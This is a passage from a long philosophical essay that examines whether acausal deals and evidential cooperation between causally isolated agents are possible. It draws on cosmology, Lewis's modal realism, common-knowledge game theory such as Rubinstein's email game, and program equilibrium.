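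The reply therefore depends on space being infinite, or on some other source of places where a counterpart could exist, and more precise measurements of flatness would not be enough to establish that. According to *How flat can you get?* (2009), a five-standard-deviation test can reliably tell a curved universe from a flat one only if the magnitude of Ω<sub>K</sub> is at least about 10<sup>−4</sup>. A closed universe with that much curvature would have roughly 140,000 times the volume of the observable part. Less sensitive tests could not reliably tell it from a flat universe, yet its volume would still be about 95 orders of magnitude too small for the reply to work.

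### The nearest duplicate

If space is infinite, it may contain exact duplicates of everything here. Tegmark estimated the distance to the nearest duplicate of our whole observable region by counting the possible contents of a region that size. Such a region has room for about 10<sup>115</sup> protons at temperatures up to 100 million degrees. Each proton position is either full or empty, so there are 2 to the power 10<sup>115</sup> possible arrangements, and you would expect to search about that many regions before finding a match. Distance grows with the cube root of volume, which gives roughly 10 to the power 10<sup>115</sup> metres. Neither the cube root nor the choice of metres over light-years makes a visible difference to a number this large. The estimate for an exact copy of you is 10 to the power 10<sup>29</sup> metres. Tegmark thinks the nearest copy is probably much closer, because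 planets and evolution produce people far more often than a random shuffling of particles would.

The calculation assumes that space is infinite and that matter has the same statistical pattern everywhere, so that whatever could have happened here does happen somewhere. Observations support the second assumption, since matter looks smoother on larger scales, and at the scale of the observable universe its density varies by about one part in 100,000. If all matter sat in a single island within infinite space, there would be no distant duplicates, but Tegmark points out that astronomers see no sign of such an island's edge.

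An exact duplicate would make a poor trading partner. If you both want less suffering in the world, it is already working toward that with the same means as you, so you have nothing to exchange. A useful counterpart reasons as you do but wants something different or has different resources. Such agents should be far more common than duplicates, so the nearest one should be much closer than the nearest duplicate.

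### Inflating bubbles and quantum branches

Eternal inflation could supply more places than a single infinite space. Inflation is a hypothetical burst of very rapid expansion in the early universe. It would explain why space is so nearly flat, and why distant regions that seem never to have been in contact have the same temperature. It also fits well with the pattern of small density variations in the microwave background. In some versions, inflation stops in one region while quantum fluctuations keep it going in others, which produces bubbles without end. Our universe would be the inside of one bubble, and others might have different particles or physical constants.

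Those observations support inflation in general, but they don't single out the versions in which it never ends. We also don't know what f would be in bubbles with different physics. It could be zero in most of them, although an endless supply of bubbles would presumably include many like ours.

The third physical route is the Everett, or many-worlds, interpretation of quantum mechanics, according to which every possible outcome of a quantum process occurs, each in its own branch of the world. Experiments support the quantum equations from which Everettians derive the branches, and they confirm decoherence, the process that stops branches from interfering with one another. But rival interpretations fit the same experiments, so the case for the branches rests largely on the claim that the equations imply them without any additions. In the informal polls Oesterheld cites, support among physicists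 ranges from 10 to 50 per cent.

Unlike the other routes, this one avoids the uncertainty about the origin of life, which dominates f everywhere else, because a branch that separated from ours in 1900 already contained life, human beings and most of their history. People in that branch have had more than a century to develop different values. But counterparts so similar to us may already be doing much of what we would want, which leaves less to gain from a deal. Physicists and philosophers also disagree about whether branching increases the total amount of reality or divides the same amount among more branches.

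Oesterheld adds two possibilities, a universe that expands and collapses in endless cycles and, more speculatively, modal realism, on which every possible world exists. Defenders of ECL point out that only one of these hypotheses has to be true. If each of the three main routes had a 40 per cent chance and they were independent, the probability that at least one holds would be 78 per cent. But the first two aren't independent, because inflation is one of the main reasons to expect space to be infinite.

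Oesterheld argues that people who are unsure whether other civilisations exist should decide mostly as though they do. Even if the probability is only 50 per cent, far more depends on a person's choice if the civilisations exist, because it then goes together with the choices of many other agents. He acknowledges that this won't persuade everyone. Someone who cares about the average welfare of all beings has more influence in a small world, and should lean the other way. The argument also resembles the bets on unlikely benefactors that made the appeal to mere probability uncomfortable, but the defender's case is stronger here because the probability of a very large world comes from physics and isn't minute.

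### From tested physics to untested places

All three routes take a theory that has passed tests here and apply it to regions nobody can observe. In *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, Tegmark (2009) defends this step by saying that parallel universes are "not a theory, but a prediction of certain theories". We don't test each consequence of a theory separately. If inflation or quantum mechanics passes the tests we can perform and implies that unobservable regions exist, anyone who rejects those regions has to find a fault in the theory.

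He also argues that observations in our own region can refute a theory about unobservable ones. For example, the oxygen around us refutes a theory of 666 universes that all lack oxygen. His example from actual cosmology is a strongly curved open universe, which some cosmologists once favoured. That model contains infinitely many regions like ours, but fewer than one in a thousand of them would show spots in the microwave background as large as those we see. Cosmologists therefore rejected the whole model after mapping only our region. Tegmark admits that such tests require a rule for how common each kind of region is, and that for some multiverse theories nobody has found one.

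The cosmologist George Ellis, a prominent critic of multiverse proposals, thinks this concedes too much, because no one could ever observe the other regions and belief in them depends on extending known physics far beyond the conditions in which anyone has tested it. Another critic compares the measured flatness of space to a railway track that runs straight for the few kilometres one can see. Someone looking at that track has good reason to expect another kilometre of it, but little reason to think it goes on forever.

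One reply is that this is the ordinary problem of induction. We have no proof that the laws of physics will hold tomorrow either, but we still expect them to. The horizon is also only the limit of our view, which is why it is centred on us. An observer near its edge would see as far beyond it as we can see from here, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the galaxies stopped just where our view does.

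I think the reply succeeds against anyone who would stop at the horizon, but it does not bring us to infinity.

The equations of general relativity allow both a closed universe and an infinite one, so the tested laws do not settle whether space is infinite, as they settle what happens to the photon that crosses the horizon. Concluding that space is infinite requires a further assumption about its overall shape. That assumption is reasonable, and inflation lends it some support, but it deserves less confidence than the laws. There is good evidence for a world a thousand times larger than the part we can see, which is a short extrapolation. But the calculation that a counterpart exists may require a much larger world, for which the evidence is weaker.

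### Observations that would change the estimate

Among findings about N, a firm measurement of negative Ω<sub>K</sub> would weaken the reply most. Tegmark puts the number of habitable planets in our observable region at 10<sup>20</sup> or more. If space were closed and near the ACT limit, that estimate would imply about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> in all of space, and a suitable agent would be likely only if f were above roughly 10<sup>−23</sup> per planet. A closed universe would also fit poorly with eternal inflation, whose usual versions put us in a slightly open bubble. A firm positive value would favour an infinite space, if the curvature we measure continues beyond the horizon. The Everettian branches would lose their support if an experiment showed that the standard quantum equations break down for large objects.

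Evidence from biology could matter more than any of these. If explorers found life on Mars or on a moon of Saturn, and could show that it began independently of life on Earth, the origin of life could hardly be a one in 10<sup>100</sup> event, and most of the long tail in Sandberg and colleagues' distribution would disappear. Intelligence might still be rare, but even the lower bounds on the size of space would then give some support for the existence of a counterpart.

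All these discoveries would affect only p. In the empty room, where d was 0.6 and the benefit ten times the sacrifice, a p of one half meant that k had to exceed one third. Raising p to 1 lowers that threshold to one sixth, and no further discovery about the size of the world can lower it more. Oesterheld notes that acausal trade, as people usually describe it, requires the parties to have models of each other, whereas superrationality requires only that they reason alike. An infinite world would almost certainly contain both agents who think about beings like you and agents who never do, but the arithmetic behind that conclusion does not give the proportion between them.

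## Modal realism and picking out a counterpart by description

Every physical argument for a distant counterpart requires f, the chance that a suitable agent arises in any one place, to be above zero. Modal realism doesn't need this assumption. It is David Lewis's thesis that every way a world could be is a way that some world is, and that all these worlds exist in the same sense as ours. On this view, if there could be an agent who wants what you can supply, knows all about you and always keeps its side of a bargain, then there is one, and p equals 1. This is the most extreme form of the reply that a large enough world contains a counterpart, and it doesn't depend on any observation.

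Blomfield (2008), in *Modal Agnosticism*, explains that our world, in Lewis's sense, includes everything at any distance from us in space or time. It therefore includes galaxies beyond the horizon and any bubble universe connected to ours by space. Nothing in another world is any distance from us, or earlier or later than anything here. Since a cause must stand in some temporal relation to its effect, the worlds cannot affect one another. The inhabitants of each world call their own world "actual", much as people call wherever they are "here".

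Lewis's main argument for believing in the worlds is that they are useful. In an interview with Linch, the philosopher Neil Sinhababu gives the example "If there were no gravity, there would be no solar system". The sentence seems true, but it describes nothing that ever happened. On Lewis's theory, it describes the worlds most like ours that lack gravity, and those worlds contain no solar system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Metaphysics* compares this argument to the way scientists believe in things they cannot observe because a good theory needs them. Sinhababu adds that hardly anyone accepts Lewis's theory, though it impresses many who reject it.

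### How anyone could know about other worlds

Alvin Goldman gave the causal theory of knowledge its classic statement in 1967. According to this theory, you know a fact only if it is causally connected to your belief in an appropriate way. Goldman imagined a man who sees hardened lava around a mountain and concludes that it erupted centuries ago. If the lava came from the eruption, the man knows that the mountain erupted. But suppose someone had removed all the lava, and much later someone else, who had never heard of the eruption, scattered lava there to make the place look volcanic. The man's belief is still true and the scene looks the same to him, but he is right only by luck.

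On the causal theory of knowledge, a common cause of the fact and the belief is enough, which is how we can know about a ship that has sailed out of reach. But an agent in another of Lewis's worlds shares no causes with us, so the theory seems to rule out knowing anything about it.

Paul Benacerraf, in *Mathematical Truth* (1973), showed that a causal theory of knowledge also has difficulty accounting for mathematical knowledge. He compared the claim that there are at least three large cities older than New York with the claim that there are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17. The sentences look alike, so it is natural to say that one is about cities and the other about numbers. But numbers don't cause anything, so if knowledge requires a causal connection, nobody knows that the claim about perfect numbers is true, even though mathematicians can prove it.

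In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis replied that we plainly have mathematical knowledge, and that this is more certain than any theory of knowledge that denies it. A critic might object that numbers are abstract, whereas Lewis's worlds are concrete and contain donkeys, which we learn about through some contact with them. Lewis thought that whether we need such contact depends on whether the fact could have been otherwise. *How to be a modal realist* (Dorr 2010) quotes him as saying that knowing there are donkeys at our world requires causal acquaintance with them, "or at least with what produces them". On Lewis's view, knowing that there are donkeys at some world or other requires no such acquaintance.

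Lewis's reason was that a causal connection makes a belief depend on its subject. If the donkey in front of you had wandered off, you would have stopped believing it was there. But on his view the totality of worlds could not have lacked donkeys, just as the number seventeen could not have failed to exist, so there is no alternative for a causal connection to rule out.

This explains why we might not need contact with other worlds, but not how we know what they contain. To explain that, Lewis relied mostly on a principle of recombination: for any two things, some world contains copies of both side by side, provided there is room for them. If there could be a dragon and there could be a unicorn, there could be a dragon next to a unicorn. We imagine an arrangement and test it against the principle, usually without noticing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Lewis may still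 need to explain how we know the principle is correct.

The philosopher John Divers regards this gap as a reason for agnosticism. According to Blomfield, Divers argues that causal isolation prevents us from knowing about other worlds through experience, and that it is unclear how anyone could know about them without it. He concludes that we have no warrant for believing in any world but our own. Lewis's comparison with mathematics is a good answer to the claim that such knowledge is impossible, but a weaker one to Divers. Mathematics has proofs, and people who doubt modal realism can accept every one of them. The evidence for other worlds is that positing them improves a philosophical theory, and most philosophers do not think that is enough.

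Even if Lewis was right, his answer covers only claims about what exists in some world or other, such as the claim that some agent in some world reciprocates with people like us. An agent beyond our horizon would belong to our world and might never have existed. To know that such an agent reciprocates with people like us, we would need, by Lewis's own standard, some causal acquaintance with such agents or with what produces them. The physical arguments are meant to meet that standard by appealing to the laws and early history that we share with distant galaxies.

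You also can't learn from his answer which agent you are dealing with. For every agent who would reciprocate, there is another, identical up to the moment of decision, who would not. Knowing that both exist is like knowing that some lottery tickets win and others lose, which doesn't help you work out whether yours will win.

### Scepticism and indifference

Lewis considered two objections that also affect acausal deals. One is that modal realists should stop trusting induction, because countless people in other worlds have had exactly your experiences up to now and will see the regularities they rely on break down tomorrow. Lewis replied that everyone already admits that induction could fail, and that believing the people for whom it fails really exist gives you no further reason to expect to be one of them.

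This reply, if right, is awkward for a believer in acausal deals. You already knew that a devoted partner was possible. If the real existence of deceived people is no reason to change what you expect, it is not obvious why the partner's real existence should change what you do. The believer has to say that the cases differ because you care about what happens in the partner's world, whether or not you expect to experience any of it.

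That leads to the other objection, which Robert Adams had raised. If every possible evil happens somewhere, preventing one here doesn't reduce the total, so it seems pointless. Lewis thought this should trouble only someone who wants to improve the sum of everything. Most people care about their own conduct and the people around them, and a drowning child in another world is no reason to ignore one in this world.

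This is a reasonable defence of ordinary morality, but it removes the motive for a deal with someone in another world. If you care only about your own world, nothing a counterpart does matters to you, so the benefit b is zero. If you care about all worlds alike, everything a counterpart could do is already happening somewhere, whether you pay or not. Evidential decision theory does not restore the motive, because a modal realist already knows that the totality of worlds contains every possibility, so the payment is not good news about what it contains. The payment could be news about how *much* of the totality goes well, but only given a measure over the worlds, which modal realism does not supply. Neither case covers someone who cares about one particular inhabitant of one other world.

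### A girlfriend in another world

Sinhababu's *Possible Girls* (2008) is about such a person. He wrote it when he was single, lonely and reading Lewis. The paper is meant to be funny, but it gives the most explicit method anyone has offered for picking out a partner in another world. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. If modal realism is true, every possible person exists, including lonely women in other worlds who accept modal realism and therefore believe in worlds like ours.
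2. Some of these women have in mind a description of a world that is complete down to its particles, and the world that fits it is ours.
3. Some of them love a man in that world, and he is Neil Sinhababu. Because the description is so detailed, such a woman loves him and not one of his counterparts in Lewis's sense, the similar men in other worlds.
4. He can pick out one of these women by describing her as someone who loves him in this way, and adding enough detail to exclude the others.
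5. Each of them then has the other in mind and loves the other, although nothing can ever pass between them.

The description itself provides the mutual knowledge. *Impossible lovers and trans-world love letters* (2018), a discussion on the forum MetaFilter, quotes a passage in which Sinhababu thinks of his possible girlfriend and realises that she knows he is doing so, because "she knew every temporal part of me down to a microphysical description". He feels more motivated to be a worthy man, and his posture straightens. This is close to an acausal deal, because he behaves as she would wish and she loves him in return.

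In his abstract, reprinted in *Paper of the Day*, Sinhababu anticipates the objection that we can't be related to a merely possible person in the way love requires, and he maintains that we can. Modal realists need some relations to hold between worlds, because Lewis's theory explains what could have happened to you by comparing you with similar people in other worlds. Similarity and fitting a description don't require causal contact. They may not be enough for love, which many people would think requires some shared history. A deal doesn't require the parties to feel anything, but it does require each party's conduct to be evidence about the other's.

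### Does the description pick out one person?

Willard Van Orman Quine, a critic of talk about merely possible things, asked whether the possible bald man in the doorway is the same man as the possible fat man in the doorway. In Lewis's theory, each possible man is complete in every detail, so the question has an answer once we specify which men we mean. But infinitely many possible men are bald and in a doorway, so the phrase "the possible bald man" doesn't pick out any one of them.

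Sinhababu's complete description of our world deals with this problem fairly well from the woman's side. It excludes every world that differs from ours by even one atom. It would also distinguish him from an exact copy of his body in a distant part of an infinite universe, as long as their surroundings differed somewhere. It fails if our world repeats itself perfectly. In Leslie's universe with two mirror-image halves, or in a cosmos that repeats the same history without beginning or end, every description that fits Sinhababu also fits a duplicate. He can still single himself out by saying "I", but a woman in another world can't use his word "I" to refer to him. Some worlds might also be exactly alike. Sinhababu told Linch that there is one world for each way things could be, which would rule this out, but Lewis left the question open.

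Picking out the woman is harder for him. If he adds that she has grey eyes and plays the cello, infinitely many women still fit, in worlds that differ only in the number of sand grains on some distant planet. There are uncountably many worlds, but only countably many finite descriptions in any language with a finite alphabet, so most worlds have no finite description of their own. He could specify one world exactly by giving simple laws and a simple starting state, but then he would have to work out its whole history to learn whether anyone in it loves him. He could instead choose the first suitable woman in some ordered list of such worlds, but who she is would depend on the order.

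This matters more for monogamy than for acausal deals. Sinhababu says his special tools are unnecessary for anyone happy to have infinitely many partners, and Oesterheld's proposal does not require a unique partner either.

### Imagining someone is not enough

A description picks out nobody if it describes something impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* notes that some things cannot happen, and modal realism supplies only possible people. One reader of Sinhababu's paper suggested adding to the description that the woman can cross between universes and will appear in your room in exactly ten seconds. Lewis's worlds are causally isolated, so none of them contains a woman who will arrive here from another world, even though she is easy to imagine.

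Other impossibilities may be harder to notice. Recording which of Tegmark's 10<sup>115</sup> proton positions contain a proton, in our observable region alone, would take far more memory than any human brain has. A woman who knew all this would need a very different mind, a much larger world, or a shorter description from which she could calculate the rest. She may still be possible, since modal realism includes worlds of many sizes with many different laws, but we can't conclude that she is just because we can describe her in a sentence.

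### What the description accomplishes

Even if the partner you describe is possible, writing mutual knowledge into the description produces no new evidence. In the empty room, p was 0.5 and k was 0.4. If you describe your partner there as "a counterpart that considers agents like me", k rises to 1 but p falls to 0.2, so their product is still 0.2.

Modal realism appears to avoid this problem because p is 1 for every possible being, however detailed the description. Even someone who thinks modal realism very improbable could describe a being who promises a benefit large enough to make up for that improbability. But they could also describe a being who knows them just as thoroughly and will provide the same benefit only if they refuse the first being's deal. Modal realism gives them no more reason to act on the first description than on the second.

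In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unseen planet should be, and astronomers found Neptune close to that place. He later described another planet, Vulcan, to explain the orbit of Mercury, but Vulcan didn't exist. Both descriptions were of planets in our solar system, so either could have turned out to be false. For a modal realist, a description of a possible partner can't fail in this way. Sinhababu told Linch that some versions of the television character Buffy won't want the relationship you have in mind but others will, so you can specify one who does. Doing so clarifies what you want from a partner but gives you no evidence about whom you should expect to find.

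Picking out a partner by description also creates a false appearance that the partner's behavior depends on yours. Suppose one stranger guesses that a coin will land heads and another guesses tails. "The stranger who guessed right" is right whichever way the coin lands, but neither stranger's guess depends on the coin. Now suppose you describe your partner as "the being who knows what I do and reciprocates if I pay". If you pay, the description fits a being whose account of your world includes your paying. If you keep your money, it fits a different being, whose account includes your keeping it. Both beings exist whatever you do, and your choice doesn't change how either acts. Learning that you have paid tells you which of them you were describing, but it isn't good news about either. The choices of two agents who reason alike may really depend on each other, but that dependence comes from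 their likeness and not from the description.

Readers of the paper raised a version of this problem about the love letters. One objected that every letter sent or received adds a condition to the description, so Sinhababu keeps changing girlfriends. Another replied that the woman he means has known from the start about every letter he will ever write. On this reply he has only one girlfriend, but his future letters help to determine which woman she is.

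It is doubtful that she *knows* about him. If modal realism is true and she understands it, she can know that some world fits her description of ours, because every possible world exists. But she can know the same about a description of a world where Sinhababu is a dentist, or one where he never reads Lewis. Her attention to our world is no better supported than another woman's attention to one of those worlds.

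If knowing about us means having found out that someone like Sinhababu lived and wrote a paper, as historians find out about the dead, she would need some connection with him or with what produced him. Causal isolation rules that out, so a description that requires both isolation and this kind of knowledge fits nobody. A weaker description, which requires only that she have an accurate account of our world in mind, may well fit someone. But her account would be true without being connected to the facts it describes, like the belief of the man looking at the scattered lava. If a counterpart has a reason to think about agents like us, that reason must come from something in its own world.

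## Whether the counterpart could know about you

Suppose a suitable counterpart exists, and something in its world has led it to think about distant agents. It might know about you while you know nothing about it, as a historian knows about people who never heard of the historian. One-way knowledge can't support a deal, because the one who doesn't know about the other has no reason to do anything for it. Each has to take the other into account, and it may also matter whether each knows that the other is doing so.

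Game theorists call a fact mutual knowledge if everyone in a group knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Hofstadter's superrational players needed common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student has heard that the instructor will be late, but each thinks she is the only one who has. If a student then announces it to the class, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact becomes common knowledge. David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in *Convention* (1969), and the game theorist Robert Aumann independently defined it in a different way in 1976.

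Lederman (2017) argues in *Common Knowledge* that common knowledge need not be too much for a finite mind, because people already have infinitely many beliefs. For every number *n* above zero, he believes that nobody has seen Santa Claus exactly *n* times. He also discusses an example from the philosopher Jane Heal that suggests how people could acquire common knowledge easily. Two diners hear a loud quarrel at the next table, and one grimaces at the other. Both can take in the whole scene, including the fact that both are taking it in, so each further layer of knowledge follows from the one before. By contrast, if one diner drops a piece of potato and the other politely pretends not to notice, both know what happened, but it is not out in the open between them.

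Causally isolated agents are never in a common situation where each can see what the other notices. They may share logic and mathematics, but each must reach its conclusions about the other alone.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that players can have a great many layers of knowledge and still be much worse off than players with common knowledge. In the version that Lederman presents, two players, Row and Column, each choose between a safe move and a risky one. The safe move always pays 0. A fair coin decides which of two games they are in. In the bad game, the risky move costs a player 2 whatever the other does. The good game has these payoffs:

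| Payoff to Row, payoff to Column | Column takes the risk | Column plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Row takes the risk** | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **Row plays safe** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Only Row sees how the coin lands. If the game is the good one, Row's computer automatically sends a message to Column's. Column's computer confirms that the message arrived, Row's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has the same chance of getting lost, say one in ten, so the exchange eventually ends. Each player then learns only how many messages his or her own computer sent.

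If Row's computer sent nothing, the game is the bad one and Row plays safe. If Column's computer sent nothing, either the game is bad (probability 0.5) or it is good and the first message got lost (probability 0.05). The bad game is ten times as likely, so Column plays safe too.

Now suppose Row's computer sent one message and received no confirmation. Row knows that the game is good. Either the message got lost, with probability 0.1, or it arrived and the confirmation got lost, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance that Column never heard, and so plays safe, is therefore 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526. Even if Column would take the risk after hearing, Row's expected payoff from the risky move is only 0.474 × 1 − 0.526 × 2, or about −0.58, so Row plays safe.

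Column is in the same position if Column's computer has sent one message. Row is slightly more likely to have missed that message than to have sent a reply that got lost, and we have just seen that Row plays safe after missing it. The same calculation applies at every later stage. After each computer has sent a hundred messages, both players know that the game is good, know that the other knows, and so on through about a hundred layers, and they still play safe. A more reliable connection wouldn't help. Even if only one message in a million got lost, the risky move would still be worth about −0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* reaches the same result with a gain of 2 and a loss of 4.

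This is Hofstadter's reverberant doubt in an exact form, and many people find the conclusion hard to accept. In his dissertation, *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman describes two generals who will win a battle only if both attack. They exchange seventeen messages during the night and then stay in camp, and he imagines them trying to explain this to the king. In experiments with the electronic mail game, players often coordinate, though less often than after an open announcement. Lederman's explanation is that each player has a rough idea, from ordinary life, of how many messages most people need before they act.

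The result also depends on the details of the game. If one message in ten got lost, the players could coordinate if the gain were more than about 1.11 times the loss. They could also coordinate if both knew that the computers would stop after a fixed number of messages. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and finds that they can coordinate as long as messages seldom get lost. Monderer and Samet showed in 1989 that a high enough probability at each layer can be sufficient, so players don't need certainty.

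### With no messages at all

Rubinstein's proof does not carry over directly to isolated agents. It works because a player always thinks it more likely than not that the other is one message behind, and with these payoffs the risky move is worth making only if that chance is below one third. Isolated agents have no messages to lose. Each may still suspect that the other stopped thinking about the deal one step earlier, but nothing in their situation determines how likely that is, so the chance need not be above one third. Acausal deals also usually offer gains much larger than the losses they risk. If the gain were ten times the loss, the proof would no longer keep Row and Column from making the risky move.

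People can coordinate without messages, too. The economist Thomas Schelling described a couple who lose each other in a department store and meet again because each goes to the place that seems obvious to both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they succeed because they know each other's tastes and experiences. Experience also helps people coordinate in the electronic mail game, but nobody has experience of how isolated agents behave.

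Lederman argues that common knowledge isn't necessary. Suppose his generals send no messages, but an angel who has foreseen the battle visits each general separately and says, truthfully, that the other will attack. Neither knows what the angel told the other. Both can still rationally attack, because each general needs only a belief about what the other will do.

But a party to an acausal deal has different incentives from a general. A general who is sure that the other will attack does best by attacking, whereas a party who is sure that the counterpart will pay does best by keeping the money. The angel's message would therefore ruin the deal.

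### Why pay if the counterpart will pay anyway?

The reader who found a hidden causal link in the story of the apple and the charity also asked what would happen without it. You would then believe only that someone far away thinks you will probably put the apple in place, and donates for that reason. The charity would get its money whether or not you placed the apple. According to this dependence objection, if the counterpart does its part because it predicts that people like you will do theirs, you seem to gain whether or not you do yours.

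Suppose you can produce either one unit of what the counterpart wants or half a unit of what you want, and the counterpart faces the same choice in reverse. Call producing what the other wants cooperating. If you both cooperate, you get 1, and if neither does, you get 0.5. If only the counterpart cooperates, you get 1.5, so you would do best by looking like someone who cooperates without being one. When you cooperate, you give up 0.5, and the counterpart's cooperation is worth 1 to you. Even if p and k are both 1, cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the probability that the counterpart cooperates by more than 50 percentage points.

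Whether it could do so depends on how the counterpart makes its prediction and on what you already know. Suppose the counterpart pays if most agents like you pay, and that it somehow knows whether they do. If you have surveyed thousands of these agents and found that 90 per cent pay, your own choice tells you almost nothing more, d is close to zero, and you should keep your money. But if you have no survey, and think it equally likely that 90 per cent or 10 per cent of them pay, your choice is informative. Paying should make you 90 per cent confident that most of them pay, and keeping should make you only 10 per cent confident. That gives a d of 0.8, which is enough. (If you can tell which way you are leaning before you decide, though, the leaning may already have told you most of what the choice would.)

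So the counterpart's expectations have to vary with what you actually do, and it isn't enough for it to have you in mind. The main proposals for how this could happen are that it might read your code, simulate you, or reason as you do.

### Reading each other's code

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004, though others had studied the idea before him. In this setting, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then outputs a move. A pair of programs is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

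In the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest cooperative program checks whether the other program's text is identical to its own. It cooperates if so and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate, and if one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects. But one extra space in either text makes both programs defect.

A more tolerant program searches for a proof that the other will pay it, and pays if it finds one. Two such programs will pay each other rather than wait forever, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It says that if a formal system can prove that a particular statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. If the statement that both programs pay is provable, each program will find the proof and pay, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this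 conditional, so it can also prove that both programs pay, and each program pays when it finds that proof.

Another program runs the other player's program and copies its answer, except that with a small probability it pays without running it. This exception stops two copies of the program from simulating each other without end. If the probability is 5 per cent, the chain of simulations stops after 20 runs on average. The program always pays a player who always pays, and pays one who never pays only 5 per cent of the time, so d is 0.95.

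This fully answers the dependence objection, since the other party calculates its move from your program. But it requires the agents to exchange code, and isolated agents can't send each other anything. Listing every possible program of a given length wouldn't solve this. The list might include your counterpart's program, but there are 2<sup>1000</sup> programs of just a thousand bits, and you couldn't tell which of them was running somewhere else.

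One proposal tries to do without the exchange. Each party lets the same small program, a "contract", have some influence over its behaviour. The contract is simple enough for each party to find on its own, and it gives the same result whoever works it out, just as 23 plus 17 is always 40. Two agents could therefore both know exactly what the contract recommends while knowing very little about each other. A sceptic asked how you could tell that a giant, messy agent would follow the contract instead of laughing at you for wasting your resources on it. The proposal's defender replied that you needn't predict any particular agent, because the contract only has to reason about the whole class of agents that might adopt it. This reduces what you need to know, but it doesn't answer the sceptic, because you can understand a program perfectly and still have no idea how many agents follow it.

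### Simulating each other

If you can't read the counterpart's code, you might still model it well enough to predict it, and it might do the same with you. But its behaviour depends on its model of you, which includes a model of it, which includes another model of you, and so on. If every model has to be complete, the calculation never ends, so at least one party has to stop and decide before it is certain what the other will do.

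Even one layer of simulation may take too much computing power. Suppose that a faithful simulation needs as much computing power as the agent it simulates, and that each party can spare a tenth of its own. You can simulate the counterpart only if it has at most a tenth of your computing power, and it can simulate you only if you have at most a tenth of its. These can't both be true, so at least one party must use a simpler model, which may leave out whatever determines whether the other party keeps its side of the deal.

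The parties might avoid this problem by taking turns. A small agent, simple enough for others to model, commits itself to repaying anyone who helps it. A larger agent models it, finds the commitment and helps. The small agent then grows until it can model the larger one, checks that the larger one helped, and repays it. The forum commenter who sketched this scheme also pointed out that an agent has to commit itself while it is small and likely to choose badly.

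In a 2026 post, *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*, Tom Davidson suggests that someone may be simulating us to make acausal deals. Our civilisation seems almost able to bind itself to deals. Simulating it would show who ends up with power, what they value and whether they want to trade. Even people who ran the simulation for entertainment could sell the results to neighbours who wanted to make deals.

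A commenter objected that the multiverse contains too many civilisations to simulate them all, so would-be traders can only take a sample and base their decisions on its statistics. A civilisation could then benefit from others that never simulated it, without doing its part of the trade. If enough civilisations did this, the trade might break down. This is the same objection as before, because the statistics are the same whether or not one civilisation outside the sample does its part.

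The reply was that if each civilisation simulates a million others, then each should have a million simulators, however many civilisations there are. Simulators could give good things only to the civilisations they see giving good things to their own simulations. The respondent thought this arrangement would be stable once established, but wondered whether we could reach it.

The count is right on average for any finite number of civilisations, but it doesn't make the knowledge mutual. Suppose there are 10<sup>20</sup> civilisations and each picks its million at random. The expected number that you simulate and that also simulate you is a million times a million divided by 10<sup>20</sup>, or one in a hundred million. You would pay one set of strangers and a different set would pay you. That need not matter, as in Drescher's argument. The dependence objection also weakens the arrangement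 only a little, because someone who watches a faithful simulation of you will see you keep your money if you do keep it.

The rule is hard to follow because a simulator that sees you give nothing to a civilisation can't tell from that alone whether you are free-riding or refusing to reward a free-rider, as the rule requires. To find out, the simulator has to examine what you saw in your own simulation, and perhaps what that civilisation saw in the simulations it ran, which brings back the regress. A simulator that doesn't check this will punish you for enforcing the rule. A situation where nobody gives anything is also stable, since nobody then sees anyone giving. If there are infinitely many civilisations, the average number of simulations per civilisation has no definite value without a measure.

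The respondent also suggested that when the civilisations you simulate run simulations of their own, you could insert your universe into them, so that each side simulates the other. But this would happen only inside your simulation. You would learn how the simulated civilisation treats you when it sees you, but the original, whose simulations you cannot change, may never simulate you. The idea would work only if the original were unsure whether it is the original. If it might be a copy inside your simulation, its actions might affect how you treat it. This may be why another participant thought that even causal decision theory allows some trade based on simulations.

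### Relying on likeness

Agents that reason alike may not need to model each other. The twins in the prisoner's dilemma don't, and ECL extends this to strangers by treating your decision to cooperate as evidence about a distant agent's decision, even if you don't know which agent it is.

*Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a post on common confusions about ECL, notes that in classic acausal trade you usually want to verify that the other agent is cooperating, while in ECL you don't. It tentatively adds that learning a lot about your partner is good for classic acausal trade and bad for ECL. One possible reason, illustrated by the angel's visit, is that once you know what the other agent will do, your own choice no longer gives you evidence about theirs.

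Defenders of ECL argue that you can use only a small part of the correlation between your choices and other agents'. Suppose you give money away out of kindness, and people like you all over the universe do the same. You would have given the money anyway, so the correlation played no part in your decision. To use the correlation, you have to take it into account when you decide. But then you are no longer reasoning like the many agents who never consider such correlations, however similar to you they are in other respects. Your choice is then evidence mainly about agents who do consider them.

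The mutual knowledge condition therefore still applies, in a weaker form. The counterpart must have thought about agents in your position and what their choices reveal, though it needn't know anything about you in particular. If a billion agents make most of their decisions as you do, but only one in ten thousand has thought about acausal deals, you have a usable link with only a hundred thousand of them, so similarity alone does not raise k to 1.

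People who accept all this still disagree about how strong the usable link is. Some think it weakens sharply when the counterpart is not an exact copy, even if it accepts the same decision theory and differs only in mood or in small details of its situation. Others think following the same decision theory is enough, because both agents face the same abstract choice of whether to adopt a cooperative policy. They expect reasoning to converge, either because there is one correct way to reason or because successful agents end up with similar methods. Hofstadter's twenty friends give some support to the first view, since they had far more in common than distant strangers would and still split fourteen to six.

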